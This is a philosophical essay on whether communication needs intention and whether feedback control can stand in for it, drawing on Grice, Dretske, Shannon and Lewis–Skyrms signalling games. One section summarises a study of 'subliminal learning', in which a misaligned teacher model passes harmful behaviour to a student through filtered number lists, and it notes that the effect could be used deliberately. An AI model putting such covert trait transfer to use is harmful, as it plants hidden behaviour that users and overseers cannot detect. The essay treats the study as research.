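# Whether communication requires intention, and whether feedback control can replace intention in machines

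## The two questions and the terms they use

The philosophy of communication studies how one person, animal or device informs another, and much of it concerns whether informing requires an intention to inform. A related dispute in the philosophy of mind is about what intention is. On one view, it is a kind of automatic control, which a machine can have as well as a person. An ordinary case of embarrassment raises both questions.

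Suppose a woman calls a new colleague by the wrong name. He can learn that she is embarrassed from her blush, or from her saying "I'm so embarrassed". Blushing doesn't seem to involve a decision. Nikolić and Hepach (2026), in *The expression of self-conscious emotions and their motivational and communicative function*, cite a brain-imaging study suggesting that blushing is a relatively automatic response to social exposure and needs no complex social reasoning. On the theories they review, onlookers can still learn from a blush that the blusher cares about the norm she broke and about their opinion of her. By contrast, the woman chooses to say "I'm so embarrassed" so that her colleague will know how she feels.

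The first question is whether information can pass from one thing to another without anyone intending it and, if it can, what intention adds. A listener can learn something from a speaker's blush as well as from her words, but she chooses only the words. The second question is whether intention is anything more than correcting behavior against a target, and whether a device that corrects itself in the right way has purposes of its own. If the listener doesn't catch a sentence, the speaker repeats it louder or in other words, and stops once he understands. She is correcting her speech against a target, much as a heating system corrects the temperature of a room, whereas she would not blush again because he missed the first blush. Some researchers in cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines) take the resemblance between speaker and heating system seriously,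 in a tradition that goes back to a 1943 paper on purpose.

### Intention, and two terms that resemble it

An intention is a state that commits an agent to bringing something about and guides the agent's conduct toward it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three forms of intention. A man can intend to walk to the bakery this afternoon, put on his coat with the intention of going, and walk there intentionally. Most theorists explain the second and third forms by a mental state of intending. Philosophers who follow Elizabeth Anscombe resist this explanation, and some of them hold that to intend to do something is already to have begun doing it. The definition above follows the majority view.

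Commitment separates an intention from a strong wish. Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans, which help people organise what they do over time. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, Bridewell (2022) gives the example of a man who has decided to walk to a bakery. He can count on bread for tomorrow's sandwich, and he cannot plan to buy more than he can comfortably carry. The other part of intention is guidance. In a model that Bridewell takes from the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie, someone who fails to grab a pen may try a different movement, pick a different pen or change the plan. This guidance looks a good deal like feedback control. Whether a control loop can also supply commitment is less obvious, and much of the second question depends on this.

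Bridewell reports experiments in which the psychologists Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe found that, in everyday judgement, people also require skill and awareness before they count an action as intentional. A beginner who aims at the bullseye and hits it once may just have been lucky. A woman who means to donate her old coat, but hands over a box without knowing the coat is inside, has not donated it intentionally.

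Intentionality is the property of being about something, which is different from intention. A thought about dinosaurs has intentionality even if the thinker intends nothing. Beliefs, hopes and hatreds have it too, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* explains, and an intention is one of many such states. The two terms are easy to confuse because the adjective "intentional" is used for both. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" toward a system means explaining and predicting its behaviour by attributing to it beliefs, desires and other states that have intentionality.

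A communicative intention is the intention to affect an audience by getting it to recognise that very intention. In an example from Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, repeated in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication*, someone asks a woman how she is feeling, and she pulls a bottle of aspirin out of her handbag. She wants the questioner to recognise that she is trying to convey that she is unwell, and to conclude from this that she is. Paul Grice built his theory of meaning on intentions of this kind. Speaker meaning is what a person means by an utterance, while literal meaning is what the words mean on that occasion. The two can differ. "Can you pass the salt?" is literally a question about ability, but most people who say it are making a request.

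### Information, signals and cues

Information, in the statistical sense, is a dependence between two things that makes the state of one reduce uncertainty about the state of the other. Stegmann (2013), in *A primer on information and influence in animal communication*, uses red deer as an example. Suppose a stag's rival is equally likely to be weak or strong. Strong stags roar frequently 80% of the time, and weak stags do so only 5% of the time. If the rival roars frequently, the chance that he is weak drops from 50% to about 6%. The calculation does not depend on what the roaring stag thinks or intends.

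A signal is an act or structure that exists because of its effect on receivers, whether evolution, learning or a designer produced it. The roaring of stags is a standard example. A cue also informs receivers but does not exist for that reason. Stegmann (2015), in *The Philosophy of Communication and Information*, describes starlings that judge how much food is left in a patch of ground by how long another starling forages there. How long the forager stays depends only on how easily it finds food. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a limping deer, whose gait shows a wolf that it is easy prey and does not benefit the deer.

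One behaviour can be both a signal and a cue. Rattlesnakes probably evolved their rattle to ward off predators, which makes it a signal. But the rattle also clicks faster when the snake is warmer, and California ground squirrels become more vigilant when they hear a warm snake, which is more agile and so more dangerous. The click rate is a cue, according to Stegmann's 2013 primer. Cues can also turn into signals. According to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 1 Summary*, which accompanies a textbook on animal communication, this usually starts when a mutant sender slightly exaggerates something that other animals already monitor. If both parties benefit, further evolution exaggerates it more. Signals therefore differ from cues in their history, and an observer cannot always tell them apart from the behaviour alone.

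*Intrapersonal and Interpersonal Concomitants of Facial Blushing during Everyday Social Encounters* recounts, for example, that Darwin played down the effect of blushing on other people, while later researchers have presented evidence that it works as a signal. In one experiment that Nikolić and Hepach review, children and adults watched their own singing performance and blushed more when an audience was present. This result fits the idea that blushing appeases onlookers, but it would also fit an automatic reaction to being watched that has no such function.

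Cartmill compares the distinction between signals and cues to the sociologist Erving Goffman's distinction between the expression a person gives and the expression she gives off. The match is only partial, because Goffman's expression given is a purposeful use of symbols, and a signal need not be purposeful. If blushing evolved for its effect on onlookers, for example, a blush is a signal, but it is still an expression given off.

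### Three claims about communication

"Communication needs intention" can express any of three claims:

- The transfer claim: information cannot pass from one thing to another unless someone intends it to.
- The signalling claim: nothing is a signal unless a sender intends its effect on receivers.
- The meaning claim: nobody means anything by an act without a communicative intention.

The transfer claim is the most ambitious. Its defender has to hold that the starling's flockmates receive no information about the food, or else find someone who intended them to have it. The signalling claim allows for any number of cues, but alarm calls are a problem for it. Vervet monkeys give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and monkeys that hear a call respond as they would to the predator. Stegmann reports that even researchers who defend animal communication concede there is no evidence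 that the callers intend to inform anyone. A defender of the signalling claim could deny that the calls are signals, or could take Dennett's stance and credit the monkeys with intentions because doing so improves her predictions, whatever is going on in their heads. Several philosophers instead drop the signalling claim and keep the meaning claim. They distinguish weak communication, which is information transfer, from strong, Gricean communication, and allow animals only the weak kind.

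An argument about one claim may not bear on the other. The example of a limping deer is no objection to Grice, because he wanted to know what it is to mean something. Showing that human speakers have elaborate intentions wouldn't support the transfer claim either, because hearers might learn plenty even if speakers had no such intentions.

A sender can also intend something without having a communicative intention. Warren and Call (2022), in *Inferential Communication*, contrast a sender who wants another animal to do something for her with a sender who wants to *tell* the other to do it. An ape that presents its shoulder to a companion may want only to be groomed. Primatologists call this "intentional communication", so a finding of intentional communication can fall well short of what the meaning claim requires. They often use "meaning" more loosely too. *Assessing flexibility in meaning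 and context in non‐human communication* describes broad agreement that researchers can determine what a signal means whenever the signaller aims to change the recipient's behaviour.

### The parts of a feedback loop

Behaviour is goal-directed when it tends toward one outcome and adjusts when something interferes. For instance, a driver who finds her usual road blocked takes another. McShea (2012), in *Upper-directed systems*, identifies two features of systems that seem to behave this way. Persistence is returning to the earlier path after an error, and plasticity is finding the same path from different starting points. Some neuroscientists use a stricter definition. *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice* reserves the term for agents that know what their actions bring about and choose them using an internal representation of the outcome they want. This comes close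 to including intention in the definition, which would prejudge the second question, so the looser definition is a safer place to start.

Negative feedback is one way to produce goal-directed behaviour in a device, such as a car's cruise control. A sensor measures the car's speed, and the system compares it with the reference value, or setpoint, which is the speed the driver chose. The system then reduces the gap between the two by giving the engine more fuel if the car is too slow and less if it is too fast. The sensor measures the new speed and the cycle repeats. Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, likewise describe an agent that takes measurements, compares them with a setpoint and tries to minimise the error.

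The feedback is "negative" because the action shrinks the gap. When a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker, the feedback is positive, and a small noise grows into a howl. The device uses feedback because its sensor measures the effect of its action. If it set the fuel supply once and never measured the speed again, the car would slow down on the first hill and stay slow until the road changed.

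### Three strengths of the feedback claim

Devices of this kind made it natural to speak of goals outside biology. Tugby mentions heat-seeking missiles, speed governors and thermostats. But the thought that feedback can stand in for intention comes in different strengths:

- Identity: an intention just is feedback control of the right kind.
- Explanation: feedback control does the explanatory work that intentions do, whether or not they are the same thing.
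- Description: calling a feedback device purposeful is a useful way to talk about it, and no more than that.

The identity thesis is the most vulnerable to counterexamples, because one clear case of the right kind of loop without an intention, or of an intention without the loop, would refute it. Its defenders also have to define "the right kind" of loop without relying on the concept of intention.

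To test the explanatory thesis, we can look for conduct that an intention explains and a feedback loop does not. The man who plans tomorrow's sandwich around today's walk to the bakery is a possible example. McShea makes a roughly equally broad claim about a different mechanism. He argues that food-seeking organisms, thermostats, torpedoes and people pursuing goals share an organisation in which an entity moves within a larger structure that contains it.

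Levin and Resnik are closest to the descriptive thesis. They hold that a system has a goal when the tools of cybernetics, control theory or behavioural science let an observer predict and control it effectively. They keep the word "purpose" for agents that can think about having goals. They would probably object to "no more than that", because they treat each description of a system's goal as a hypothesis that experiments have to support. But a description can pass that test without settling whether the device has any inner state resembling a person's intention.

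All of this assumes a fairly sharp line between systems that intend and systems that do not, and McShea and Babcock doubt that there is one. If they are right, the identity thesis might be true of some systems to a degree, rather than simply true or false.

The two questions overlap when the intention to be replaced is communicative. A feedback loop that replaced it would have to measure whether an audience had recognised what the sender was trying to do, and act to correct the failure if it had not. Recognition is much harder for a sensor to measure than the speed of a car.

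### What machines mean and want

People now ask both questions about software. If a chatbot writes "I'm so embarrassed", a reader may wonder whether the words are like the woman's sentence, like her blush, or like neither. When a program pursues a task, people readily say what it wants. Bridewell's example is AlphaGo, the program that played the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. People described it as wanting to win, and Lee could predict its moves only by asking what a rational opponent who was trying to win would do. Bridewell thinks nothing inside the program had the structure of an intention, a belief or a desire. He complains that such language hides how little it explains, and that readers have to work out how the words apply. "AlphaGo wants to win" could be a good description even if the identity thesis is false.

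*From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning*, a January 2026 paper on AI agents, proposes explicit criteria for a purposive artificial system. The system must keep its goals coherent under disturbance, and to do so it must modify its actions and, when necessary, the goals themselves. Cruise control would fail that last condition because it never revises the speed the driver set.

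## A photograph, a fuel gauge and a student model: information nobody means to send

A driver sees from her fuel gauge that the tank is nearly empty. Neither the fuel nor the gauge intended her to learn this. The case seems to refute the transfer claim, that information passes only if someone intends it to. A defender could reply that a needle has merely moved and that "information" is a loose word for what the driver gets from it, but engineers have had an exact measure of information since 1948, and it applies to fuel gauges as well as telegrams.

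### How much information the gauge carries

Suppose the gauge has only two readings, "empty" and "not empty". The tank is empty half the time, and the gauge is right 90% of the time whichever state the tank is in. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, measures the information that gets through as the receiver's uncertainty about the source before the signal arrives, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards:

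information = H(tank) − H(tank, given the reading)

H stands for entropy, Shannon's measure of uncertainty. To calculate it, multiply the probability of each possibility by its base-2 logarithm, add up the results and reverse the sign. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For the gauge:

- Before the driver looks: −(0.5 log 0.5 + 0.5 log 0.5) = 1 bit.
- After she looks: −(0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits.
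- Information carried: 1 − 0.47 ≈ 0.53 bits.

A gauge that is right 90% of the time carries less than 0.9 bits, because the person reading it doesn't know which readings are wrong. Shannon makes the same point with a line that sends 1,000 binary digits a second and gets 1% of them wrong. The line carries 919 bits a second, rather than the 990 you would get by subtracting the errors. A gauge that worked by tossing a coin would be right half the time and carry no information.

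The measure also differs from ordinary talk of "informing" in two ways. If a mechanic crossed the wires so that the gauge was wrong 90% of the time, it would still carry 0.53 bits, and a driver who knew about the wires could use it just as well. The measure is also symmetrical, so the tank carries as much information about the gauge as the gauge does about the tank. It shows how closely two things depend on each other, but it doesn't show which of them, if either, is the source. To say that information passed from the tank to the gauge, we also need to know that the fuel level moves the needle and not the other way round.

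The calculation uses only the probability of each state of the tank and the probability of each reading in each state, so it doesn't involve intention. A rust stain on the tank that tracked the fuel level equally well would carry the same 0.53 bits. Shannon describes the destination of a message as the person or thing "for whom the message is intended", but none of his formulas include this intention.

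Shannon writes that messages often have meaning, but that the semantic aspects of communication are "irrelevant to the engineering problem". An engineer has to build a system that works for every message someone might select, and she can do that without knowing what the messages mean. Shannon's remark is about the scope of his theory. It supports the view that we can measure information without mentioning intentions, but it does not show that people could mean things without having intentions.

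### Dretske's stricter account

Bits measure how much information a reading carries, but not what that information is. The philosopher Fred Dretske gave an account of what it is in a 1981 book, which he summarised in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (Dretske, 1983). On his account, a signal carries the information that something is so only if the probability that it is so is 1 given the signal and less than 1 without it. His example is a fuel gauge, which carries the information that there is some fuel left only if, given the reading, it is certain that there is.

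The 90% gauge fails this standard. When it reads "not empty", there is a 90% chance that the tank has fuel, so the driver does not have the information that there is fuel, even when there is. But Dretske calculates the probability relative to what the receiver already knows, so if the gauge goes wrong only on steep hills and the driver knows she is on level ground, the reading does carry the information.

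Dretske gives three reasons for insisting on certainty. First, with a threshold of, say, 90%, a signal could carry the information that a ball is red and the information that it is large, but not the information that it is red and large, because the chance of both could be below 90%. Second, information would get lost in copying. He thinks that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. He calls this the xerox principle, and any threshold below 1 violates it. Third, information should be enough for knowledge. If someone draws a ball at random from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, nobody can know just from the contents of the bag that the ball is red, and any cut-off between 94% and certainty would be arbitrary.

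In *Probability and information*, a commentary published alongside Dretske's summary, Suppes argues that this standard belongs to an idealised world. No particle counter in a complicated experiment is 100% efficient, but it would be absurd to say that such experiments convey no information. He accepts the results that Dretske finds unacceptable. Conclusions that depend on several uncertain premises should be less certain than each premise, and copying does introduce errors, so information is lost as it passes along a chain. Shannon's measure quantifies the loss. If a friend reads the 90% gauge and reports the reading over a phone line that transmits it correctly 90% of the time, the report matches the tank 82% of the time and carries about 0.32 bits, compared with 0.53 for the gauge reading itself.

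Dretske answers the worry that nothing is ever certain by treating the normal working of an instrument as a fixed background. A meter's spring could break, or a prankster could tamper with the meter, but he ignores such possibilities when he works out what a reading conveys. If we counted them, he says, we would also have to say that no refrigerator is ever empty, since there are always some molecules in it. This deals with remote possibilities, but not with a gauge that is wrong one time in ten in ordinary use, and Suppes points out that much of what people call information comes from such sources. I would therefore take Dretske's condition to apply to what can give us knowledge, and use Shannon's looser notion for what a signal transmits.

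The transfer claim is false on either notion. Dretske states that information does not depend on anyone interpreting it and that it existed before any minds did.

His strict definition makes error hard to explain. If the needle sticks at "not empty" after the tank has run dry, we would naturally say that the gauge is wrong. But under this definition the gauge cannot carry the information that there is fuel, because there isn't any. Dretske holds that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. The stuck gauge therefore has no false content, so it is unclear what it is wrong about. This matters to Dretske because he wants to explain beliefs in terms of information, and beliefs are often false.

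His solution is that learning gives some brain structures the role of carrying a certain piece of information. A structure keeps that role even when it fails to perform it, and a false belief is such a failure. If the same account applies to the fuel gauge, something has to give the gauge its role, and the obvious candidate is the person who designed it to show the fuel level. A rust stain that stopped tracking the fuel wouldn't be wrong about anything, because it never had that role. So we may still need an intention to explain how the gauge can be wrong, even if we don't need one to explain how it carries information.

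### Grice's two kinds of meaning

Paul Grice's theory of meaning also begins with the possibility of error. In *Meaning* (1957), he compares "Those spots mean measles" with "Those three rings on the bell mean that the bus is full". It makes no sense to say that the spots meant measles but the patient didn't have it. Someone can sensibly say, though, that the three rings mean the bus is full, and then add that it isn't full because the conductor has made a mistake. Grice calls the first kind of meaning natural and the second non-natural. Natural meaning resembles information in Dretske's sense, since neither can be false.

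The two kinds differ in other ways. We can infer from the rings that the conductor meant, or should have meant, that the bus was full, whereas nobody meant anything by the spots. We can also put what the rings mean in quotation marks ("the bus is full"), but it would be odd to say that the spots meant "he has measles".

Grice's question is what has to be true for a person to mean something, non-naturally, by an utterance. He uses "utterance" broadly, so that it covers gestures and drawings as well as words. His answer is that the person must intend three things:

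1. that the utterance produce some response in an audience, such as a belief;
2. that the audience recognise that she intends this;
3. that this recognition be at least part of the audience's reason for responding in that way.

Grice adds the second and third clauses to exclude cases that the earlier clauses wrongly allow. Suppose a man leaves someone else's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that the detective will suspect its owner. He intends to produce a belief, which satisfies the first clause, but he hasn't *told* the detective anything. The second clause excludes this case because his plan depends on the detective not noticing his intention.

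It does not rule out Herod, who presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist on a dish. He intends her to believe that John is dead, and presumably intends her to recognise this intention. A child who feels faint and lets his mother see how pale he is can also satisfy both clauses. Grice thinks that Herod and the child deliberately and openly let someone know something, which he distinguishes from telling.

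The third clause comes from a comparison between a photograph and a drawing. Suppose I show Mr X a photograph of another man being too familiar with Mrs X. Grice denies that I, or the photograph, meant anything by this in the non-natural sense. Mr X would have become suspicious even if I had left the photograph in his room by accident, so it hardly matters whether he recognises my intention. Now suppose I show him a drawing I made of the same scene. If he thinks I am just doodling or making a work of art, he has no reason to believe anything about his wife. The drawing can inform him only if he sees that I intend it to.

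Grice uses another example to explain why he includes the word "reason" in the third clause. He imagines a man who blushes whenever he recognises a special grunt, having learned that the grunter wants him to blush. The grunter intends the man to blush, and the man does so because he recognises that intention. But Grice doesn't think the grunt means anything, because the man can't help blushing. The audience must have control over the response, so that recognising the intention gives them a reason to respond and doesn't merely cause the response.

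### What the intention adds

The photograph carries information because light from the scene fixed the image, and a different scene would have produced a different image. But I can draw a couple embracing whether or not they ever did, so my drawing is evidence about them only if I know what happened and am trying to convey it. By recognising my intention, Mr X learns that the drawing may be such evidence.

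The second link has a wider range. A camera has to be there at the time, but I can draw or describe something that left no trace, or something that will happen tomorrow. However, the link is only as reliable as my knowledge and honesty. Mr X has to consider whether I might be mistaken or lying, which he wouldn't have to do if he had found the photograph by accident.

Recognising an intention can also destroy information. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the detective would form a very different belief if he knew who had left the handkerchief. He had taken it as a natural trace of its owner, and learning of the plan would show him that it was not. Intention therefore changes what a signal is evidence for, and does not always add to the information in it.

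The two routes can lead to the same conclusion. A spontaneous frown is a natural sign of displeasure, like a blush of embarrassment. If I frown on purpose to show you my displeasure, you will probably also conclude that I am displeased. Grice argues that the deliberate frown still means something, even though the result is the same. If you could tell that my frown was deliberate but did not take it as an attempt to convey displeasure (perhaps I am practising for a play), you would have much less reason to think me displeased.

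A fuel gauge fits awkwardly into this scheme, as do traffic lights, which Grice discusses. He is inclined to say that a red light means that traffic is to stop, but finds it very unnatural to say that the local authority meant this when the light changed just now. Still, he thinks there is "some sort of reference to somebody's intentions". The same seems true of the gauge. Somebody designed it to inform drivers, which makes it a signal, but nobody intends anything by a particular reading, and the driver doesn't need to recognise an intention to believe it.

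The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several counterexamples to the claim that meaning requires all three clauses. A student who writes in an exam that the Battle of Waterloo was in 1815 means it, but he isn't trying to get the examiner to believe it, because she already does. A diarist may have no audience in mind. An employee who reads out train times over a station loudspeaker may not care whether any passenger believes her. We could handle the exam case by changing the intended response, for example to the belief that the student knows the date. The diary and the loudspeaker are harder, because they seem to involve meaning without any intention to affect an audience. If so, the claim is too strong, but meaning might still require some intention, since the diarist intends to record something.

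Harris, in *Intention Recognition as the Mechanism of Human Communication*, thinks that trading counterexamples is a bad method, because philosophers have been looking for necessary and sufficient conditions since Plato with almost no success. He would rather treat Grice's idea as the psychological hypothesis that people communicate by working out each other's intentions, together with their abilities to plan and to use language. On his version, communication succeeds when the audience recognises what effect the speaker intends, so I can communicate something to Mr X even if he refuses to believe me. This makes the theory easier to test, because it now depends on what goes on in speakers and hearers rather than on our feelings about the word "mean". But Harris also gives up the claim that the theory covers everything we might call communication.

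### People who disclose more than they mean to

Like a gauge, a person can carry information without intending to send it. Dretske's example is Herman, who says he won't come to a party. His statement means only that he won't come, but it may also carry the information that he dislikes the host, or that he speaks English. Has Herman communicated these things?

In *Pragmatics of Human Communication* (1967), Paul Watzlawick, Janet Beavin and Don Jackson propose that all behaviour is communication. Watzlawick and Jackson were therapists, and according to the outline of a communication textbook, *A First Look*, they drew their axioms from patterns they kept seeing in the families they met. The best-known axiom is that "one cannot not communicate". It is appealing because if a husband stops speaking at dinner, his wife will draw conclusions from his silence, even if he says that he wasn't communicating.

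The communication researcher Michael Motley replied in 1990. Beach (1990), in *On (Not) Observing Behavior Interactionally*, reports that Motley's main worry was about making communication more or less a synonym for behaviour. Textbooks that repeat the axiom usually also say that communication is interactive, involves encoding, is an exchange of symbols, and has a degree of fidelity. Motley argued that each of these claims contradicts the axiom. For example, we can judge the fidelity of a spoken sentence by comparing what the hearer understood with what the speaker was trying to convey. A man who yawns because he is tired isn't trying to convey anything, so we have nothing to compare. Motley was less concerned with whether the axiom is true than with people accepting it alongside claims that are inconsistent with it.

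Beach objects that Motley looks only at senders. In one example, Motley passes someone in a corridor and says "Hi" without being aware of any goal. When he gets no reply, he is likely to notice that he had a goal and failed to achieve it. Beach points out that Motley leaves out the other person. A greeting makes a reply due, so both people can notice when none comes. The same silence would have conveyed nothing if nobody had said hello. This seems to me a better account of what silence can convey than either the axiom or Motley's explanation in terms of goals. Beach also objects that the axiom begins with "one", as if communicating were something a single person did.

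Demeter (2012) argues that the axiom is either false or meaningless. Shannon's measure suggests a similar choice. If "communicate" means to carry some information about something, the axiom is almost trivially true, since anything a person does at dinner shows at least that he is alive and in the room. If it means to carry information about what the others want to know, the axiom is false. When a man is silent at every meal, whatever his mood, his silence carries no information about that mood, just as a stuck needle carries none about the fuel. The axiom is also false if communicating requires a communicative intention, because people do many things without one.

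We can still account for unintended disclosure. Németh T. (2008), in *Verbal information transmission without communicative intention*, distinguishes the communicative use of language from a merely informative use, and notes that one utterance can be both at once, toward different people. Suppose a woman on a train phones her sister to say that she has resigned. She communicates this to her sister. The man in the next seat also learns it, though she didn't intend to tell him. He might learn more than the sister does if he works for the same company. Whether the utterance was communication therefore depends on which listener we have in mind. Németh T. also holds that we cannot evaluate what people do with words without considering their intentions. I think this is right about the woman on the train, because without her intentions we couldn't say what distinguishes her sister from the man who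 overheard.

### Subliminal learning

In these cases someone looks at the signal and draws a conclusion. *Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues, describes an experiment with language models, which are programs that generate text. Information passed from one model to another without showing up in the text in any way a reader would notice.

The researchers gave GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, a standing instruction that it loved owls. They then had this model, the "teacher", continue lists of numbers, and threw out any answer that contained anything except numbers in the required format. Next they trained a fresh copy of the original model, the "student", on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The data never mentioned owls or any other animal, but when the researchers asked the student in various ways to name its favourite animal, it answered "owl" more than 60%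 of the time, up from 12% before the training. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction showed no comparable rise.

A student can also pick up harmful behavior this way. In another version of the experiment, the teacher gave harmful answers after training on insecure computer code. The researchers filtered its number lists again, this time also removing numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave harmful or hostile answers to nearly 10% of a set of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for the control students.

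Two findings suggest that the numbers did not contain a hidden hint about owls. The preference did not appear when the researchers put the numbers in the model's prompt instead of training it on them. The effect also generally failed when teacher and student came from different starting models. A hint should work on any model able to detect it, but this effect depended on whether the two models began with the same parameters (the internal values that determine what a model produces).

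Cloud and colleagues also prove a theorem that helps to explain this. Suppose that training moves the teacher's parameters away from the shared starting point by a small step, *d*. Its outputs then change by roughly J*d*, where J is a table of how sensitive each output is to each parameter. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared error between its outputs and the teacher's, that step is proportional to JᵀJ*d*, where Jᵀ is J with rows and columns swapped. The dot product of the two steps, which shows whether they point the same way, is proportional to |J*d*|², which cannot be negative. So the student never moves away from the teacher, and it moves toward the teacher unless *d* has no effect on the outputs for the training inputs. The inputs can be about anything, because they only affect J. The argument needs a shared starting point, because otherwise the student's table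 would differ from the teacher's and the dot product would not reduce to a square.

The theorem doesn't fully explain the owls. It covers a single small training step, while the real training took many, and the owl teacher got its preference from an instruction rather than a change to its parameters. A smaller experiment is closer to the theorem. The researchers trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, then trained a student to match that network's extra outputs, which had nothing to do with digits, on images of random noise. The student correctly classified more than half of a set of real digits, as long as both networks had started from the same parameters.

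Later work suggests the effect is fragile. Simon Schrodi and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025), traced it to a small number of places in the data where teachers with different preferences would have continued the text differently. Leaving these places out of training mostly removed the effect, and paraphrasing the prompts usually did too.

This is transfer in the statistical sense. Students trained on number lists from different teachers turned out differently, which could not have happened if the lists had not depended on the teacher's preference. The numbers therefore contained information about the preference, although nobody could read it off and the teacher had no instruction to put it there. This is another counterexample to the transfer claim, and a more surprising one than the fuel gauge.

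It is probably not signalling. The researchers produced the lists to test their effect, but nothing had shaped the patterns in them to produce that effect. The teacher would have produced the same numbers if no student had ever trained on them. In a signalling game, sender and receiver adjust to each other's success, but here nothing about the student's later behaviour reached the teacher. The numbers are like a cue in this respect, but a cue informs its receivers. A starling that watches another bird forage finds out something about the food, whereas the student does not seem to find out that its teacher prefers owls, but only acquires the preference itself.

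Someone who knew about the effect could use it deliberately by publishing number lists to give other people's models a certain trait. The lists would then be signals, because they would exist for their effect on receivers, but they still wouldn't mean anything in Grice's sense. The student's change doesn't depend on recognising anyone's intention, and recognising it would give the student no reason to change. The student is like the man who blushes at the grunt, except that he knows what the grunter wants.

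## Learning automata and robots that come to signal

The number lists in the owl experiment were probably not signals, because the student's later behaviour had no effect on the teacher. But when a sender and a receiver both gain or lose by what the receiver does, a code can develop between them even if neither knows it is communicating. This is a problem for the signalling claim, that nothing is a signal unless a sender intends its effect on receivers.

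### Lewis's game

The standard model of signaling comes from the philosopher David Lewis's *Convention* (1969). Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020), in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, explain that Lewis wanted to defend the idea of conventions of meaning against W. V. Quine's attack. He began with simple cases such as Paul Revere's lantern code, in which one lantern meant the British were coming by land and two meant they were coming by sea.

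In the simplest version of the game, the world is in state 1 or state 2, each half the time. The sender sees the state and sends signal A or signal B. The receiver sees only the signal and performs act 1 or act 2. The payoffs, with the sender's first, depend on whether the act matches the state:

| | Act 1 | Act 2 |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| State 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The table leaves out the signals because sending one doesn't reduce the payoff, and neither signal suits one state better than the other. The sender has four possible rules: A in state 1 and B in state 2, the reverse, always A, or always B. The receiver also has four, so there are sixteen combinations. Two of them, called signalling systems, succeed every time. Another two fail every time because the receiver has the sender's code backwards. The other twelve succeed half the time because at least one player does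 the same thing whatever happens.

Once the players have a signalling system, neither has a reason to leave it, because a player who changed rules alone would do worse. How they arrive at one is harder to explain, because the two systems are equally good. They could agree on one in advance, but then they would already have a language. Lewis's players are rational and have common knowledge, so each expects the other to follow the code, knows that the other expects this, and so on. According to Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, this is enough for such agents to maintain a sign system. A sender with these expectations also has something close to a communicative intention, since she sends B to get the receiver to perform act 2 and relies on his knowing that this is her aim. Lewis's version of the game therefore does not refute the signalling claim.

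Brian Skyrms, whose book *Signals* appeared in 2010, kept the game but replaced rational choice with natural selection or, in some cases, a simple form of learning (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, 2017).

### Learning a code from urns

In one such form of learning, a player chooses each option with a probability proportional to the reward it has brought so far. In an urn model of this process, the sender has one urn for each state, containing balls marked A and B, and the receiver has one urn for each signal, containing balls marked 1 and 2. Every urn starts with one ball of each kind. The sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state and sends the signal marked on it. The receiver then draws from the urn for that signal and performs the act marked on the ball. Both players return their balls, and each adds another of the same kind to the same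 urn only if the act matches the state. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) still uses this model, and describes one ball of each kind as a common starting point.

Here are four possible rounds. Each urn's column gives the number of balls of each kind after the round.

| Round | What happens | Sender, state 1 (A, B) | Sender, state 2 (A, B) | Receiver, signal A (1, 2) | Receiver, signal B (1, 2) | Chance of success next round |
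|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 50% |
| 1 | State 2, signal A, act 2: success | 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 1 | 51% |
| 2 | State 1, signal A, act 2: failure | 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 1 | 51% |
| 3 | State 1, signal B, act 1: success | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 56% |
| 4 | State 2, signal A, act 2: success | 1, 2 | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 2, 1 | 59% |

The success in round 1 is luck, but it makes A more likely in state 2 and act 2 more likely after A. This works against the players in round 2, because the receiver now has a two-in-three chance of answering A with act 2, which is wrong in state 1. In round 3 they happen to find the other half of the code. By round 4 both are drawing from urns that favour the right ball.

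There is a formula for the last column. Let *a* and *b* be the numbers of A and B balls in the sender's urn for state 1, and *c* and *d* the numbers in the urn for state 2. The receiver's urns hold the same numbers in a different arrangement, since every success adds a ball on each side. The chance of success in the next round is

1/2 + (*ad* − *bc*)² / [2(*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)]

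After round 4, *ad* − *bc* is 1 × 1 − 2 × 3 = −5, and the second term is 25/288, or about 0.09. This term cannot be negative, so the players never do worse than chance on average. They do exactly as well as chance when *ad* = *bc*, meaning the sender's two urns contain the same mix and the signal gives no information about the state.

Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, in *Learning to signal* (2009), prove that with probability 1 these players end up with a perfect code, in that the proportion of rounds they win approaches 100% as play continues. Each of the two signalling systems is equally likely to emerge. The process could in principle settle on either code or in a state of babbling, where *ad* = *bc*, but babbling is unstable. If the urns lean slightly toward one code, further play on average makes them lean more, and if they don't lean at all, the randomness of the draws soon tips them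 one way or the other. The hardest part of the proof is ruling out a drift toward the extreme cases in which one state or one signal loses its whole share of the balls. The theorem covers only the long run and doesn't give the number of rounds the players need.

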